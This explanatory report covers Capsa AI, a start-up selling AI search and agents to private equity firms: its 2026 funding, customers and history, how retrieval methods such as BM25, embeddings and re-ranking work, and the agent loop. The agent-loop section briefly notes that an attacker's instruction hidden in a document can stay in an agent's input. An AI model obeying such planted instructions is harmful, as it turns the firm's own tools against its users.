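# Capsa AI's $18 million funding round and its AI platform for private equity

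## What did Capsa AI announce, and who are its customers?

Capsa AI is a start-up with offices in London and New York that sells software to private capital firms, which invest in companies and loans that do not trade on public markets. The software builds a searchable index of the documents, emails and deal records a firm already holds, and uses AI agents to answer questions and draft documents from that material. Capsa AI calls the product an "AI operating system", although it does not run a computer as Windows does. It works on top of programs the firm keeps using, such as Outlook for email and SharePoint for shared files.

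A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to read and write language. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as search and code. If an analyst asks an agent to profile a company, it can search the files of the analyst's firm, open the accounts it finds, calculate growth rates and write up the result. Without those files, the model would have little information to use, because it was not trained on the firm's private records.

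### The funding round

Capsa AI announced on 9 June 2026 that it had raised $18 million in a Series A round, according to PYMNTS's *Capsa AI Secures $18 Million to Expand Private Capital Intelligence Platform* (2026). The venture capital firms TX Ventures and Pivot Investment Partners co-led the round, and Bek Ventures joined them. Earlier backers Outward VC, Antler and Cornerstone VC invested again. Several angel investors (individuals who invest their own money) also took part, including Paul Forster, co-founder of the job site Indeed.

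A seed round is usually the first sizeable sum a start-up raises from outside investors, to build a product and find its first users. A Series A typically follows once the company has a product and some paying customers and wants money to grow. In both rounds, investors normally receive shares and don't expect to be repaid. They profit only if someone later buys the shares for more than they paid.

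The $18 million round in June 2026 brings Capsa AI's total funding to $20 million. Its seed round in September 2024 raised £1.7 million, or a little over $2 million, so the two rounds account for nearly all of the total. The company had 14 employees at the time of the new round, according to BusinessCloud. It plans to spend the money on expanding in the United States, hiring engineers and sales staff, and developing the product's agent and indexing features, but it has not published how much will go to each.

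Most of the press coverage goes back to one text. Crowdfund Insider's *Capsa AI Raises $18 Million Series A* attributes its account to "a company statement", and other outlets carry the same figures and the same quotation from the chief executive, so their reports add little confirmation. Lewis Silkin (2026), the law firm that advised TX Ventures, published its own notice on 16 June with the same amount, the same two lead investors and the participation of Bek Ventures. The firm was advertising its work and is hardly neutral, but it worked on the investment and would know who led the round. Its notice supports the reported terms but gives no evidence of how well the business is doing.

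The coverage doesn't give Capsa AI's valuation, so the share of the company that investors bought for $18 million isn't public. For example, it would be a fifth if they valued the company at $90 million including the new money, or a tenth at $180 million. Capsa AI gave growth rates but no starting revenue figure. It also named no customers, as The Next Web's *Capsa AI raises $18M to build the 'AI operating system'* pointed out.

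### How a private equity firm works

Private equity is the part of private capital that buys stakes in companies, often whole companies, to sell them later at a profit. A private equity firm invests mostly other people's money, which it raises for a fund from pension funds, university endowments, insurers and similar bodies. These are known as limited partners, and are called fund investors below. The firm, known as the general partner or fund manager, chooses the investments and looks after them.

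In September 2026 the Canadian firm Radical Ventures secured more than $1 billion for a new fund, with commitments from some of the country's largest pension investors, as Didymus reported in *Radical Ventures lands $1bn-plus first close for late-stage AI fund* (2026). Radical backs technology companies and does not do classic buyouts, but its fund works in much the same way as a buyout fund. Investors commit a sum at the start and pay it in parts as the manager finds investments. A fund commonly runs for about ten years. The manager usually charges an annual fee, often near 2% of the money, and keeps a share of the profits, often a fifth.

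Buyouts can be large. S&P Global lists an agreement by the buyout firm CVC to buy the animal nutrition and health business of DSM-Firmenich, a Swiss company, valued at about €2.2 billion, with the seller keeping a 20% stake. In a buyout like this, the fund manager takes control and normally borrows part of the price. Growth equity firms buy smaller stakes in companies that are expanding fast. Private credit firms lend to companies instead of buying them, but investigate borrowers in much the same way.

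Suppose a family wants to sell a company that makes industrial valves. Its bank sends a short, anonymous summary to fifty possible buyers. An interested fund manager signs a confidentiality agreement and receives a longer sales document. The firm logs the opportunity in its customer relationship management (CRM) system, a database of contacts and deals. This search for companies to buy is called sourcing, and most opportunities end at this stage.

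If the firm stays interested, it begins due diligence, the investigation of a company before an investor commits to buying it. The seller opens a data room, a restricted online archive of the company's accounts, customer contracts, leases, employment terms and lawsuits, which may hold thousands of files. The deal team reads them, hires accountants and lawyers to check what it can't check itself, and builds a spreadsheet that projects profit and debt for the next several years. The team looks for risks such as a customer that accounts for 40% of sales and can leave if the company changes hands, a right that may appear in only one clause of one contract.

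The team then sets out its case in an investment memo, and an investment committee of senior partners decides. Committees often send a team back with questions, so one deal can produce several versions of the memo. If the committee approves and the bid wins, the firm owns the valve company for perhaps four to six years. It sits on the board, reads the monthly figures, changes managers or buys a competitor, and eventually sells. For the sale, it sets up its own data room for the next buyer's analysts to read through.

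| Stage | Records it leaves | Where they tend to end up |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Sales summaries, call notes, reasons for turning a deal down | Inboxes, the CRM system |
| Due diligence | Copies of data room files, advisers' reports, question lists, the financial model | Shared folders, spreadsheets on laptops |
| Investment memo | Drafts, comments, the final version | SharePoint, email attachments |
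| Committee decision | Minutes, follow-up questions, conditions | Email, a partner's own notes |
| Monitoring | Monthly accounts, board papers, revised forecasts | A reporting system, more spreadsheets |
| Sale | Sales documents, bids, the final return | A new data room, advisers' files |

A private equity firm might examine two hundred companies in a year and buy four. These numbers are invented, but the proportion is not unusual. Most of what such a firm knows is about businesses it never owned, and nobody has much reason to keep those files organized. The seller closes the data room when the deal ends, and the confidentiality agreement often requires losing bidders to return or destroy what they copied. The firm's own notes and memos generally survive, but a partner's reason for disliking a company may exist only in an email to a colleague who has since left.

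In their announcement, which Startup Mag (2026) quotes at length, Capsa AI's founders wrote of knowledge held in scattered systems and in people's heads: "When they left, it left with them." The founders are selling a product to solve this problem, but independent research supports their claim that records are scattered. Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *For Private Equity and Credit Firms, Innovation and AI Adoption Slowed* (2026) found private capital firms surprisingly slow to modernise, with fragmented systems holding back their use of AI and many tasks still done in Excel. It is much harder to show that bringing those records together leads to better investments.

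### The customers

Capsa AI sells its software to fund managers for use by the people who work on deals. It serves buyout, growth equity and private credit firms, according to Pulse 2.0's *Capsa AI Raises $18 Million Series A To Build AI Operating System*, which carries the fullest version of the company statement. The company also told the press that "several of the world's largest private capital firms" already use its software and that more large installations were under way in the United States and Europe.

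Capsa AI's *Senior AI Engineer* (2026), a job advert posted nine days after the announcement, describes the customers more modestly than the announcement does, as "leading multi-billion-dollar PE firms". The two descriptions can both be true, but a firm that manages $3 billion fits the advert's description and is still far smaller than the world's largest firms, which manage hundreds of billions.

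PYMNTS mentions two American firms, Charlesbank Capital Partners and Brightstar Capital Partners, as examples of an industry that already uses AI agents to manage its deal pipeline and review memos, but it does not call either one a Capsa AI customer. In February 2026, Capsa AI advertised for engineers, saying that senior executives "from Warburg Pincus, KKR, and Goldman Sachs" had backed it (Capsa AI's *Senior / Staff AI Engineer* (2026)). These executives invested as individuals, and their employers may or may not use the product.

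Fund managers are secretive, and many forbid suppliers to use their names, which is an innocent explanation for Capsa AI's silence about its customers. The silence still makes the company harder to judge, because outsiders can't call a customer and ask how the software performs.

Finegan (2024), in *Why we invested in Capsa AI*, an article for the early investor Antler, put the combined assets of Capsa AI's customers at over $9 billion when the product launched and over $30 billion five months later, across the United States, Britain and Germany. A month after that, Espinosa (2024), in an Outward VC post with the same title, gave a figure of more than £30 billion, which is a good deal more than $30 billion, and listed only Britain and Germany. One of the two probably has the currency wrong. Either way, the sum measures how much money the customers manage and is almost no guide to how much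 they use or pay for the software, since two mid-sized firms with three analysts each trying it out could produce the same total.

### Founders and early history

Danyal Oezduezenciler, the chief executive, previously worked in finance at Citi, Deutsche Bank and the private equity firm AEA Investors, and took part in more than 50 due diligence investigations. The company's 2026 statement puts his experience in the field at over seven years. He put it at six in an interview with Outward VC (Martin (2024), in *In conversation with Capsa.AI's co-Founder Danyal Özdüzenciler*), when he had already left finance. The difference is trivial, but it suggests that the press repeated the company's text without checking it.

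He told Martin that he left his job to build his first start-up, an on-demand fashion marketplace that was a cross between the clothing retailer ASOS and the grocery courier Gorillas. He tested the idea by making the deliveries himself, cycling eight hours a day through a winter, but the business failed. He concluded that he needed a field where he had an edge, and returned to a complaint from his old career, that well-paid people lost many nights and weekends to low-skill due diligence work.

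Callum Downie, the chief technology officer, had built machine learning products at ThirdEye Labs and Standard AI. Finegan lists security threat detection and shoplifting prevention among Downie's projects. His technical experience complemented his co-founder's knowledge of the customers. All the early investors stress this pairing, as would be expected of investors explaining their own decision.

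The two started in the London residency run by Antler, a firm that takes in founders, often before they have a product, and invests in some of them. Finegan calls Antler the company's "day zero investor". She says Capsa AI launched its product with paying or trial users four weeks after entering the programme. Outward VC then led the £1.7 million seed round, joined by Cornerstone VC, Antler and a group of angel investors, and announced its investment on 5 September 2024. In 2026 the company opened its New York office, and Oezduezenciler moved permanently to the United States.

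Sources from June 2026 differ on when Capsa AI started. Pulse 2.0, The Next Web and FinTech Global's *Capsa AI raises $18m Series A for private capital AI* give 2024. PYMNTS, relying on the trade publication FinTech Futures, gives 2023. Vestbee's *Capsa AI raises $18M to build operating system for private capital intelligence* (2026) gives 2022.

Accounts written in 2024 are the better guide to the founding date because they give timings in months. Tech.eu's *8 months after founding, Capsa AI raises £1.7M* puts the founding eight months before the seed round, in about January 2024. Espinosa, writing in September, put the product's launch eight months earlier, so the founders would have entered the residency around December 2023. Finegan's article of 9 August puts the launch nearer March. These dates differ slightly but all fall in the same winter, so early 2024 is the best estimate. The founders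 may have registered a company late in 2023, which would explain the 2023 date, but no account from 2024 supports 2022.

### From due diligence chores to a fund's whole memory

The product that Outward VC funded in 2024 was narrower in scope than the current one. Tech.eu described software to which investors could "delegate" manual due diligence tasks: writing company profiles, extracting and combining financial figures from company records, analysing performance, and reviewing customer contracts. Capsa AI estimated that these tasks took up to 25% of an investor's working time. The software worked mostly from the target company's documents. An old Capsa AI job advert similarly described a platform that draws its insights from "company and market data".

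By June 2026, Capsa AI's platform had come to draw on every memo, email and decision a fund manager has on file, including those about deals it turned down. The platform still used this material for due diligence, but now also for sourcing, monitoring and back-office tasks.

Tech.eu reported in 2024 that Capsa AI would help funds use their historical deal data "in the coming months", and Espinosa wrote of plans to cover sourcing, closing and portfolio management. Writing for Antler in August 2024, Finegan already called the product "an AI operating system for private equity professionals", well before it was broad enough to fit that description. In February 2026 Capsa AI still advertised itself as a platform that "accelerates due diligence", although its engineers had by then built a system for taking in and indexing documents. By June it was advertising itself as "The AI Operating System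 for Private Capital".

Espinosa's post distinguished Capsa AI from "competitors focused solely on knowledge management", by which he meant suppliers that help a firm store and find what it knows. Two years later, the company's pitch to investors centres on that ability. Krzysztof Bialkowski, the TX Ventures partner quoted in Pulse 2.0, praised a product that "compounds" with each piece of institutional knowledge it captures. Capsa AI has kept the task automation that Espinosa liked, but it has also moved into knowledge management.

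The plan for the underlying AI changed as well. In 2024 Capsa AI meant to spend part of its seed money on its own models, and Finegan wrote that customers could already use some alongside commercial and open-source ones. The £1.7 million seed round could not have paid for training a leading language model from scratch, so the company more likely planned to adapt existing models with financial data, an approach Espinosa recommends in the same post.

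The 2026 statement describes the product as "model-agnostic", able to run on models from different suppliers, and doesn't mention proprietary models. In the February job advert, the company asks for experience with OpenAI, Anthropic and open-source models. Capsa AI may still own some small models for particular tasks, but it no longer uses them as a selling point.

The company has not publicly explained the change, but Oezduezenciler hinted at a reason in 2024. When Martin asked what kept him awake at night, he said Capsa AI had to become a platform "empowered by updates from the likes of OpenAI" and not one made obsolete by them. Renting models lets a start-up benefit from a much larger laboratory's releases instead of having to beat each one with its own model. Its competitors get the same improvements, so it needs an advantage other than the model.

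### Since June 2026

There has been little news since the announcement. Capsa AI kept recruiting, and a reposted version of its *Senior AI Engineer* advert shortens the company's name in places to "Capsa". Simplify's *Capsa AI*, a profile on a job-listing site and a weak source, lists eight open positions, an integration with LinkedIn and a set of dashboards that the company added in July. Simplify also has an item dated September 2025 about a €2 million seed round. This is almost certainly the £1.7 million round from 2024 under a later date, because a second seed round of that size would push the total well past $20 million. Neither the adverts nor the profile names a customer.

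## How does the platform make a fund's records searchable?

Suppose a private equity firm is considering a bid for a distributor of dental supplies. A partner remembers that the firm turned down a similar company in 2019 and asks the software why. In this invented case the earlier deal had a code name, Project Heron, as confidential deals often do. The firm still holds five records of it:

- an email from the seller's bank, with a scanned summary of the company's accounts
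- a spreadsheet that projects the company's profits
- a draft investment memo of 4 March 2019, which recommends a bid and puts the largest supplier's share of purchases at 28%
- the final memo of 17 May, which corrects that share to 46%, adds that the supplier can cancel on six months' notice, and recommends turning the deal down
- an entry in the firm's customer database that reads "Declined: valuation"

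The final memo contains the answer, but the partner's question doesn't include the word "Heron", and many of the firm's other files mention dentistry. The software builds an index in advance, then looks up the few passages that seem relevant to a question and gives those to a language model, because it can't give the model every file the firm owns for every question.

### What the company has disclosed

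Capsa AI has published no technical account of its software, so its job adverts are the best guide to the design. *Senior Backend Engineer* (2026), posted on 18 June, lists a "VLM-based OCR pipeline", "domain-aware search strategies" and a self-hosted search cluster. The pipeline uses a vision-language model (VLM), which accepts images as well as words, for optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into text. Capsa AI runs the search cluster, a group of linked servers, itself instead of paying a supplier to do so.

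The same advert is for someone with experience of OpenSearch, Postgres, RabbitMQ and Kafka. OpenSearch is a free search program, and a second advert from the same day confirms that Capsa AI uses it for retrieval. Postgres is a general-purpose database. RabbitMQ and Kafka pass messages between parts of a large system, so ten thousand files arriving at once can queue for processing.

It is less clear whether the product searches by meaning as well as by words. In February 2026, Capsa AI advertised for engineers who knew "vector databases", which store the numerical summaries needed to search by meaning, but its June adverts do not mention them. OpenSearch can do both kinds of search, so the company may have moved everything into that one program.

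| Step | What Capsa AI has disclosed | What is only standard practice |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Links to the customer database, Outlook, SharePoint and proprietary databases | Copying new and changed files at short intervals, along with their access permissions |
| Reading | Text recognition with a vision-language model | Reading Word and Excel files directly, without recognition |
| Splitting | Nothing | Overlapping passages of a few hundred words |
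| Labelling | Nothing | Deal, date, author and version |
| Indexing | A self-hosted OpenSearch cluster | A word index beside an index of numerical summaries |
| Search | "Domain-aware" strategies, which the company doesn't define | Keyword and meaning-based search, merged into one list |
| Re-ranking | Nothing | A second model that re-sorts the best few dozen results |
| Delivery | A choice of language models, and citations to the source | Passages placed in the model's input with their titles and dates |

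"Domain-aware" could mean that the search recognises deal names or ranks final memos above drafts, but the term could also mean very little.

### From inbox to index

Tech.eu's *Capsa AI raises $18M to expand its AI platform for private capital* (2026) calls the result of the connections a "unified knowledge layer" across a firm's existing systems. Across all customers, this layer covers millions of internal sources and tens of thousands of transactions, according to the company statement in Pulse 2.0. That is roughly a hundred sources per transaction, though both figures are vague. A data room alone may hold thousands of files, so customers probably index their own notes on most deals and complete files on only a few.

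A connector typically signs in to Outlook or SharePoint and copies everything that has changed since its last sync. This can produce duplicates, since the Heron memo may be in SharePoint and also in eleven people's inboxes. Software can catch exact copies by computing a short fingerprint of each file, but a draft that differs by one digit has a different fingerprint and enters the index as a separate document.

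Next, the platform converts each file into text. Older text recognition software reads across the page, so it can turn a table into a string of numbers with no columns. A vision-language model can keep the table's rows and headings in place, which is presumably why Capsa AI uses one. But because the model generates text instead of copying it, it may turn a smudged 46 into a plausible 48. Converting ordinary PDFs also causes errors. *Beyond Top-K*, a study of search within a single long document full of tables, found that these errors substantially weakened exact text search (*Beyond Top-K* (2026)).

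Spreadsheets need no text recognition, but a cell containing "4,310" can't be interpreted without its row, its column, the sheet name and a note forty rows higher that the figures are in thousands of pounds. The Heron spreadsheet probably has one sheet for the expected case and another for a bad year, with the same row names in both. If the deal team tracked its changes in a Word file, the file still contains the deleted 28% next to the inserted 46%, and software that ignores the tracking will read both.

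The software then splits the text into passages, because a short passage is easier to match to a question than a sixty-page memo. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026) describes one method, which uses passages of up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words, so somewhat under 400 words). Each passage repeats the last 64 tokens of the one before. The method writes tables out row by row with the column headings repeated, as in "Year: 2020 | Revenue: $5.2B". If a table is too long for one passage, the method splits it between rows and copies the header into each part.

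This method split 8,281 pages of earnings reports into 52,847 passages, more than six a page. Tables remained the hardest part even with repeated headings, and 42.1% of the system's remaining errors were on questions that needed figures from more than one table.

Splitting also separates a passage from its document. Page 14 of the Heron memo might contain the sentence "the supplier may cancel on six months' notice", with no mention of Heron, dentistry or 2019. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this separation in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*. They put each research paper among ten others and asked questions that identified it only by an author's surname or a few words of the title. Four of the five language models did better when the retrieved passages came with their paper's title and abstract. The score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 rose from 0.474 to 0.566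 out of 1. The fifth model, Sonnet 4.5, did slightly worse, and there were only 38 questions, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Labels restore some of the context lost when documents are split. An email comes with a sender and a date, but a message headed "Re: call tomorrow" may not include the name of the deal it belongs to. A file's date can be wrong because moving a folder to a new server may change the date on a 2019 memo to 2022. File names such as "IC memo v7 FINAL (2)" don't reliably identify the version the committee saw. Software can use a language model to guess the missing labels, or take the deal's name and sector from the customer database. For Heron, the most important label connects the code name to dental distribution.

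### Searching by words

A keyword index works like the index at the back of a book: for every word, it lists the passages that contain it. The usual way to rank those passages is a formula called BM25, which is also the default in OpenSearch. For a question Q and a passage D, it adds up a score for each word q in the question:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) × f(q, D) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(q, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / L)]

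Here f(q, D) is the number of times the word q appears in the passage D, |D| is the passage's length and L is the average passage length. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. A common version is IDF(q) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of passages in the index and n is the number that contain the word. The constants k₁ and b are adjustable. *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach, 2026) used the traditional values, k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75.

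If the firm's index has 100,000 passages, and "dental" appears in 50 of them and "company" in 40,000, then "dental" has a weight of 7.59 and "company" a weight of 0.92. In a passage of average length, one mention of "dental" adds 7.59 to the score and three mentions add 11.93. A word can never add more than 2.2 times its weight, so repetition alone can't put a passage at the top of the results. In a passage twice the average length, three mentions add only 9.82, because a longer text is more likely to include any given word.

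BM25 is fast and works well for names, code names and technical terms. But it doesn't match "dental-supplies distributor" to "wholesaler of oral-care consumables", so keyword search could miss the Heron memo if the deal team used the second phrase.

### Searching by meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text. A model learns from many examples to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The software computes an embedding for every passage in advance and another for the question, then looks for the passages whose lists point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

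cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides by the product of their lengths. Suppose the embeddings had only two numbers and the question's were (3, 4). A passage at (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, a close match. One at (4, −3) would score 0, which means no similarity. Real embeddings have many more numbers. The OpenAI model that Akarsu and colleagues used produces 3,072 for each text.

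With this method, the "wholesaler of oral-care consumables" lands close to the partner's question. So do the March draft and the May memo, which describe the same company in almost the same words and differ mainly in two numbers and a recommendation. Company files tend to resemble each other. In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) compared documents with their ten nearest neighbours and found an average similarity of 0.83 in a real software company's files, against 0.69 in a collection of public web pages. The more similar the documents, the harder it is to pick out the right one using embeddings.

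### Merging the two lists

Since each method finds things the other misses, many systems run both. Their scores aren't comparable, because a BM25 score might be 12 and a cosine similarity can't exceed 1. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by ignoring the scores and using only the positions in each list:

score = sum of 1 / (60 + rank)

In the dental case, a memo about a chain of dental clinics might come first in the keyword search, because it uses the word "dental" so often, but eighth by meaning. It scores 1/61 + 1/68 = 0.0311. The final Heron memo comes third by keywords and second by meaning, so it scores 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.0320 and ranks higher overall. The method favours a document that ranks fairly high in both searches over one that ranks first in only one.

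The constant 60 is a convention. Akarsu and colleagues got slightly better results with 10, and better still by averaging the two sets of scores directly. Their main experiment compared ten search methods on 23,088 questions about 7,318 documents that mixed text and tables, all from company filings and annual reports. For each method they counted how often the right document appeared among the first five results:

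| Search method | Right document in the top five |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of an imagined answer | 54.4% |
| Embeddings | 58.7% |
| Keywords (BM25) | 64.4% |
| Keywords and embeddings, with rank fusion | 69.5% |
| The same, with a short summary added to each document | 71.7% |
| Keywords and embeddings, with rank fusion and re-ranking | 81.6% |

The added summary names the company, the reporting period and the main figures, so the small gain from including it is also evidence that labelling helps. The worst-performing method has a language model write a made-up answer, then searches for documents that resemble it. Akarsu and colleagues attribute its failure to the model inventing plausible but wrong financial figures, which lead the search to the wrong documents.

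Keyword search got its strong result on questions that a language model had rewritten to include details such as the company's name, its sector and the year, so that each had only one right answer. Matching exact words helps a great deal with such questions, but much less when the partner asks about "a similar company".

Sun and colleagues provide a better test of vague questions. They used language models to generate roughly 500,000 emails, chat messages, tickets and other files for an imaginary technology company, then added misfiled documents and near-duplicates with altered facts. On 500 questions, keyword search led to a correct answer 68.8% of the time and embedding search 51.4%. Keyword search also did better on the 125 questions phrased to avoid the documents' own wording, with 44.8% correct against 32.8%. The researchers suspect that embedding models work poorly on project code names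 and internal jargon because they learn mostly from public text. But both studies used the same OpenAI embedding model, so the results may partly reflect a weakness of that model.

A design centred on OpenSearch therefore looks sensible for Capsa AI, whether or not it uses embeddings heavily. But neither study tested private equity files, which include more long memos and fewer chat messages than a technology company's files.

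### Re-ranking and delivery

An embedding model has to summarise each passage before anyone asks a question. A re-ranking model processes the question and a passage together and scores how well they fit. This is more accurate but too slow for a whole archive, so systems re-rank only the best candidates from the first search. In the Akarsu experiment, re-sorting the top 50 documents with a commercial re-ranker from the AI company Cohere raised the success rate from 69.5% to 81.6%, the largest single gain in the study.

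They also varied the number of candidates. The rate reached 88.8% with 100 candidates but fell to 45.8% with 20. They say the drop happened because the right document was often missing from the shorter list, but by their own figures the merged search had the right document in its top 20 for 87.7% of questions, so something else probably went wrong in that run.

A re-ranker would rank both Heron memos above the one about dental clinics. It might not rank the May memo above the March draft, because both are about the right company and only the date and version labels show which one the committee acted on.

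Tables cause most of the misses that remain. Akarsu and colleagues used a language model to classify 100 failures of the merged search without re-ranking, and it identified table structure as the cause of 73. "Net income" and "2019" may be in separate cells that end up far apart when the table is converted to plain text, and neither search connects them reliably.

Finally, the software puts the chosen passages in the language model's input, usually with their titles and dates, and instructs it to answer from them alone. The model can still misread them. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the right number for 34.6% of questions when it worked from the merged search results, and for only 40.3% when it received the correct document. Earlier work on the same questions reported 72–79% with the correct document, so the newer study's set-up may explain some of the shortfall. The difference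 between 34.6% and 40.3% is therefore a fairer measure of the accuracy lost to imperfect search than a comparison with the earlier results.

Search also has to find everything an answer needs. Banerjee and colleagues tested questions that depend on two to four facts from different news articles. The first ten passages retrieved contained at least one of those facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. The partner's question is similar if one document connects Heron to dentistry and another gives the reason for turning it down.

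### Missing finals and unwritten reasons

If an associate kept the final Heron memo on a laptop and only the March draft reached SharePoint, a search that worked perfectly would return the draft and the customer database entry. From these, a language model would probably answer that the deal team supported a bid, that the largest supplier made up 28% of purchases, and that the firm declined because of the price. That answer would be wrong even though each part came from a real document and had a citation the partner could follow, and the partner may then bid for a company with the same weakness. Better ranking can't fix this, but a version label could help by letting the software warn that it has a draft and no final memo.

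If both versions are in the index, the model has to choose between them. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 30 simulated workplace projects in which people share figures, find mistakes and correct them. It keeps every earlier version among its 7,140 messages, reports, slides and images. Ten language models were tested on 1,613 questions, each time with the records that an embedding search had ranked highest.

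The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 52.6% of the questions correctly when it received ten records. Its accuracy fell to 36.3% when sources disagreed, and to 32.5% when the question concerned an earlier version or a revision. In one case a deadline had moved from 1 to 2 September, and the model gave the new date when the question was about the old one. It also did poorly with images, answering 27.5% of questions correctly when the answer required two or more images, compared with 83.3% when it was in a single text record.

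Much of this was a failure of search, since the first ten records included only 41.3% of the evidence the questions required. With 50 records, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 68.0% of all questions correctly and a little over half of those about conflicts. With 100 records, its overall score rose to 75.9%. A deal team still could not rely on a system with this error rate to choose between drafts.

None of these improvements helps if nobody wrote down the reason. For example, the committee's real objection to Heron may have been that a partner distrusted its chief executive, but the partner raised this only in the meeting, and someone later picked "valuation" from a menu in the customer database. A model should answer that the records list valuation as the reason but contain no account of the discussion, though it may well just answer "valuation".

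Test results differ on how often models report that they lack an answer. All three systems in the Sun study did so on all 20 questions whose answers were missing from the files. In the test by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol identified only 65.5% of unanswerable questions when it had ten records, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a weaker model overall, identified 87.4%. Lee and colleagues made some of the unanswerable questions by changing one detail of an answerable one, so the files held something close to an answer. The Heron question is more like these, because "valuation" is in the database.

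Capsa AI's product can index a firm's scattered systems, but what people know becomes searchable only if someone writes it down. If a firm wants to be able to look up in seven years why it rejected a company, its partners need to record the real reason now.

### Long inputs and file search as alternatives

Language models can now read very long inputs, so a platform might skip the search and give the model every document. Banerjee and colleagues tested this approach on the news questions. GPT-5 answered 86% correctly when given the full text of the relevant articles and 20 others, and 60% when given ten passages from a search. This comparison favors long inputs, because the researchers made sure the right articles were included, while the search had to find them among 609. Their test with research papers is fairer, since both methods drew on the same eleven papers. Long inputs still scored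 higher with all five models, by 0.05 to 0.13 points out of 1.

The obstacle is the size of a fund's records. The longest inputs in that study had a million characters, or roughly 260,000 tokens. A fund with 200,000 documents of 920 tokens each, the average in the Akarsu study, has 184 million tokens, about 700 times as much. The firm would also have to pay for the model to read them all again for every question. Long inputs make more sense once a search has found the right deal, when the model can read the whole Heron file instead of a few passages from it. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) similarly describes search and long inputs as complementary in many practical uses. It also cites evidence that retrieved passages work better in their original order, which is a simple way to keep some of the document's meaning.

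Agents that search the raw files directly pose a more serious challenge to the prepared index. They use simple programs such as grep, which finds exact text, then read a little and search again with different words. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 830 difficult research questions over a collection of about 100,000 web documents. Using the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an agent with file tools answered 80.0% of the questions correctly, and one with an embedding search answered 69.0%. The full set cost $1,016 with file tools and $1,440 with embedding search.

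The advantage did not hold in larger collections. On a sample of 100 questions, doubling the number of documents to 200,000 more than doubled the number of steps and the cost, and accuracy fell by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%. A prepared index works better as a collection grows, although Sun and colleagues found that keyword and embedding search also missed more as their collection grew from 5,000 documents to 500,000. In their test, an agent with file tools answered 60.6% of questions correctly, fewer than keyword search, and took up to ten minutes on each. But it found more of the relevant documents when a question required all of them, which would matter to a partner who wanted a list of every healthcare distributor the firm had rejected.

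In *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026), Sen, Kasturi and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC got a result more favourable to exact text search, but on much smaller collections. They put 116 questions about long chat histories to ten combinations of language model and agent software. When the search results went straight into the model's input, exact text search beat embedding search in all ten. However, PwC's own agent started every question with 15 results from an embedding search, even in the runs meant to test exact text search alone.

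The surrounding software mattered about as much as the search method. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% with PwC's agent and 76.7% with Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5.4's score in OpenAI's Codex dropped from 93.1% to 55.2% when it had to open a file to see its search results. A fund comparing suppliers would learn more from trying each product on the fund's own past deals than from the name of the search method or model.

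Some systems combine the two approaches. In *AgenticRAG* (2026), the agent first queries a company-wide index, then searches the documents it finds for exact phrases, and opens longer passages if it needs more context. For the dental question, it could use the index to find Heron, search the May memo for "supplier", and read the surrounding pages. Capsa AI has both a search cluster and agents, so its product may well work this way, but the company has not published how its agents use the index.

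## How do its AI agents turn those records into finished work?

Suppose the firm bidding for the dental-supplies distributor wants a paragraph for its investment memo on how much debt the distributor could carry. Once a search has found the relevant documents, Capsa AI wants its agents to take the right figures from them, check that the figures are on the same basis, do the division and write up the answer in Word, instead of leaving those steps to someone at the firm.

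### The agent loop

A language model can only produce text. To make it an agent, engineers put it inside a program called a harness, which runs the tools and passes the results back:

1. The harness sends the model the task, the firm's instructions and a list of available tools.
2. The model writes a short plan and a request for the first tool, such as a search for the definition of profit in a loan agreement.
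3. The harness runs the search and adds the passages it finds to the model's input.
4. The model processes the passages, changes the plan if necessary and requests another tool.
5. The cycle repeats until the model writes an answer without requesting a tool, or until the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that work through long tasks, traces the cycle to a method called ReAct. The cycle is now so standard that only one of the 584 papers the survey collected on how agents carry out tasks was mainly about it.

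The model keeps no memory between passes, so the harness normally sends it the task's history each time. A wrong figure from the third step can therefore still be in the input at the fifteenth, as can any instruction an attacker has hidden in a document.

Capsa AI built its own harness on what it called a "streaming-first graph execution framework" in a June 2026 advert. A graph here is a set of steps joined by arrows that determine which step can follow which. For the debt paragraph, one branch could find the planned borrowing while another finds the profit figures. The calculation would run once both had finished, and an arrow could lead back to the search if a figure were missing. The graph lets engineers make some steps compulsory and leave the model to choose what to do within others. Capsa AI has not disclosed which steps it makes compulsory.

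"Streaming-first" means the software shows results as they arrive instead of waiting for the whole task to finish. An analyst can then stop an agent that has opened the wrong company's accounts. But the analyst may see a streamed sentence before any later check has run.

### Why code does the arithmetic

Lenders and buyers often measure debt against EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation), a rough measure of a business's profit before financing costs, tax and the gradual writing-off of its assets. Net debt is borrowing minus cash. If the firm plans to borrow £52.0 million and leave £6.4 million of cash in the distributor, net debt will be £45.6 million.

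Accounting rules don't set one definition of EBITDA, so each document can have its own. In this invented case, the seller's sales document adds back the full cost of closing a warehouse and includes savings the company hopes to make next year. The bank's draft loan agreement allows only £0.4 million of the closure cost and none of the savings.

| £ million | Sales document | Loan agreement |
|---|---|---|
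| Operating profit | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Depreciation and amortisation | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Cost of closing a warehouse | 0.9 | 0.4 |
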